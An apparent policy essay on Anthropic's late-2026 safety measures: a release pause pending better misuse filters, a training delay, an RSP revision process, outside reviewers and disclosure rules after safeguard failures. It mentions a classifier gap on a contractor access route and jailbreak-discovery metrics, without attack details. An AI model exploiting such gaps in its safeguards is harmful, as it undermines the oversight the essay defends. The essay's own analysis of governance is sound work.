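In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), sets out the company's voluntary measures and proposes legislation. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports two other measures. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into greater capabilities.

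The 14-day wait is easy to check, but the two weeks could pass without anyone learning anything. The release pause lasts until the filters have improved enough, which is better for safety but harder to verify. Someone has to decide how much improvement is enough, and a company that loses sales every week has an incentive to end the pause early. Outside evaluators could test the filters before the pause ends. Anthropic has already given some evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they would be well placed to do it.

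Pausing general release also closes only one route to a model. Employees, contractors and selected partners may still be able to use it. Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap was on a route for contractors, so better filters on the public product would not have fixed it.

The pause is still stronger evidence of Anthropic's intentions than a written promise, because the company is making a sacrifice now. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company only sometimes does the right thing when that means giving something up. A voluntary pause can't settle that disagreement, because the same managers could end it or decline to repeat it.

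Legislation would make safety measures less dependent on AI companies' judgment. Amodei proposes that it include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and he wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz agrees on this point.

### Fixing results while methods change

A company could set fixed requirements for the outcomes it must achieve, the events that trigger a review and the facts it must disclose, while leaving its engineers free to change techniques. For example, if a rule written in 2025 had required separate classifiers for prompts and replies, it would have hindered Anthropic's move to the exchange classifier, which reads them together and resists some attacks better.

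It is hard to set fixed outcomes for a safety process because the most important one, that nobody uses the model to cause a catastrophe, is hard to test. Years without a catastrophe would be little evidence that the safeguards worked. A company needs results it can measure sooner, such as coverage, how long jailbreaks stay open and how many hours independent testers need to find one. Because outcomes are hard to measure, it makes sense for Anthropic to keep a firm commitment to classifiers, even though they are a technique. The commitment should require a separate system to examine all traffic to dangerous models, but leave the design of that system open.

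Triggers and disclosure rules also change in practice. The May revision of the RSP changed how Anthropic updates its assessments of individual models between regular reports. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists what had changed since the previous report: two thresholds, the dates that reports cover, the redaction rules and the review process. In about six months, the company had revised something in every category that would stay fixed under this division.

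Some of those revisions added oversight, so a ban on all changes would have prevented improvements as well as any loosening. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that selects some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers requires the Trust's approval. The Trust did not request a review of the August report, and thezvi thinks it should request one next time.

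Fixing the procedure for changing the rules is more realistic. A company could make a rule stricter immediately, but to relax one it would need an outsider's approval, a published explanation and a 90-day wait. It would assess any model already close to release under both the old wording and the new. If Anthropic had followed this procedure in May, the revised weapons threshold would have taken effect on August 24, and the old one would still have applied to Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic might deny that the revision relaxed anything, so the waiting period would have to apply to every change in a threshold unless the outsider agreed that the change only made the threshold stricter.

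Because of the delay, a rule that turned out to block harmless research would stay in force for three months. An emergency exception would help researchers, but managers under pressure could call an approaching launch an emergency. A safer exception would let the company depart from the rule only if it immediately published what it had done and why.

Disclosure is the easiest of the three to keep fixed, because it leaves the company free to act. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most RSP revisions, showing which words have changed. METR accepted Anthropic's right to redact private information from its review, but kept the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. After a safeguard fails, a company could likewise keep the details of the attack secret, but say that it has left something out and whether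 its account of the risk depends on the missing part.
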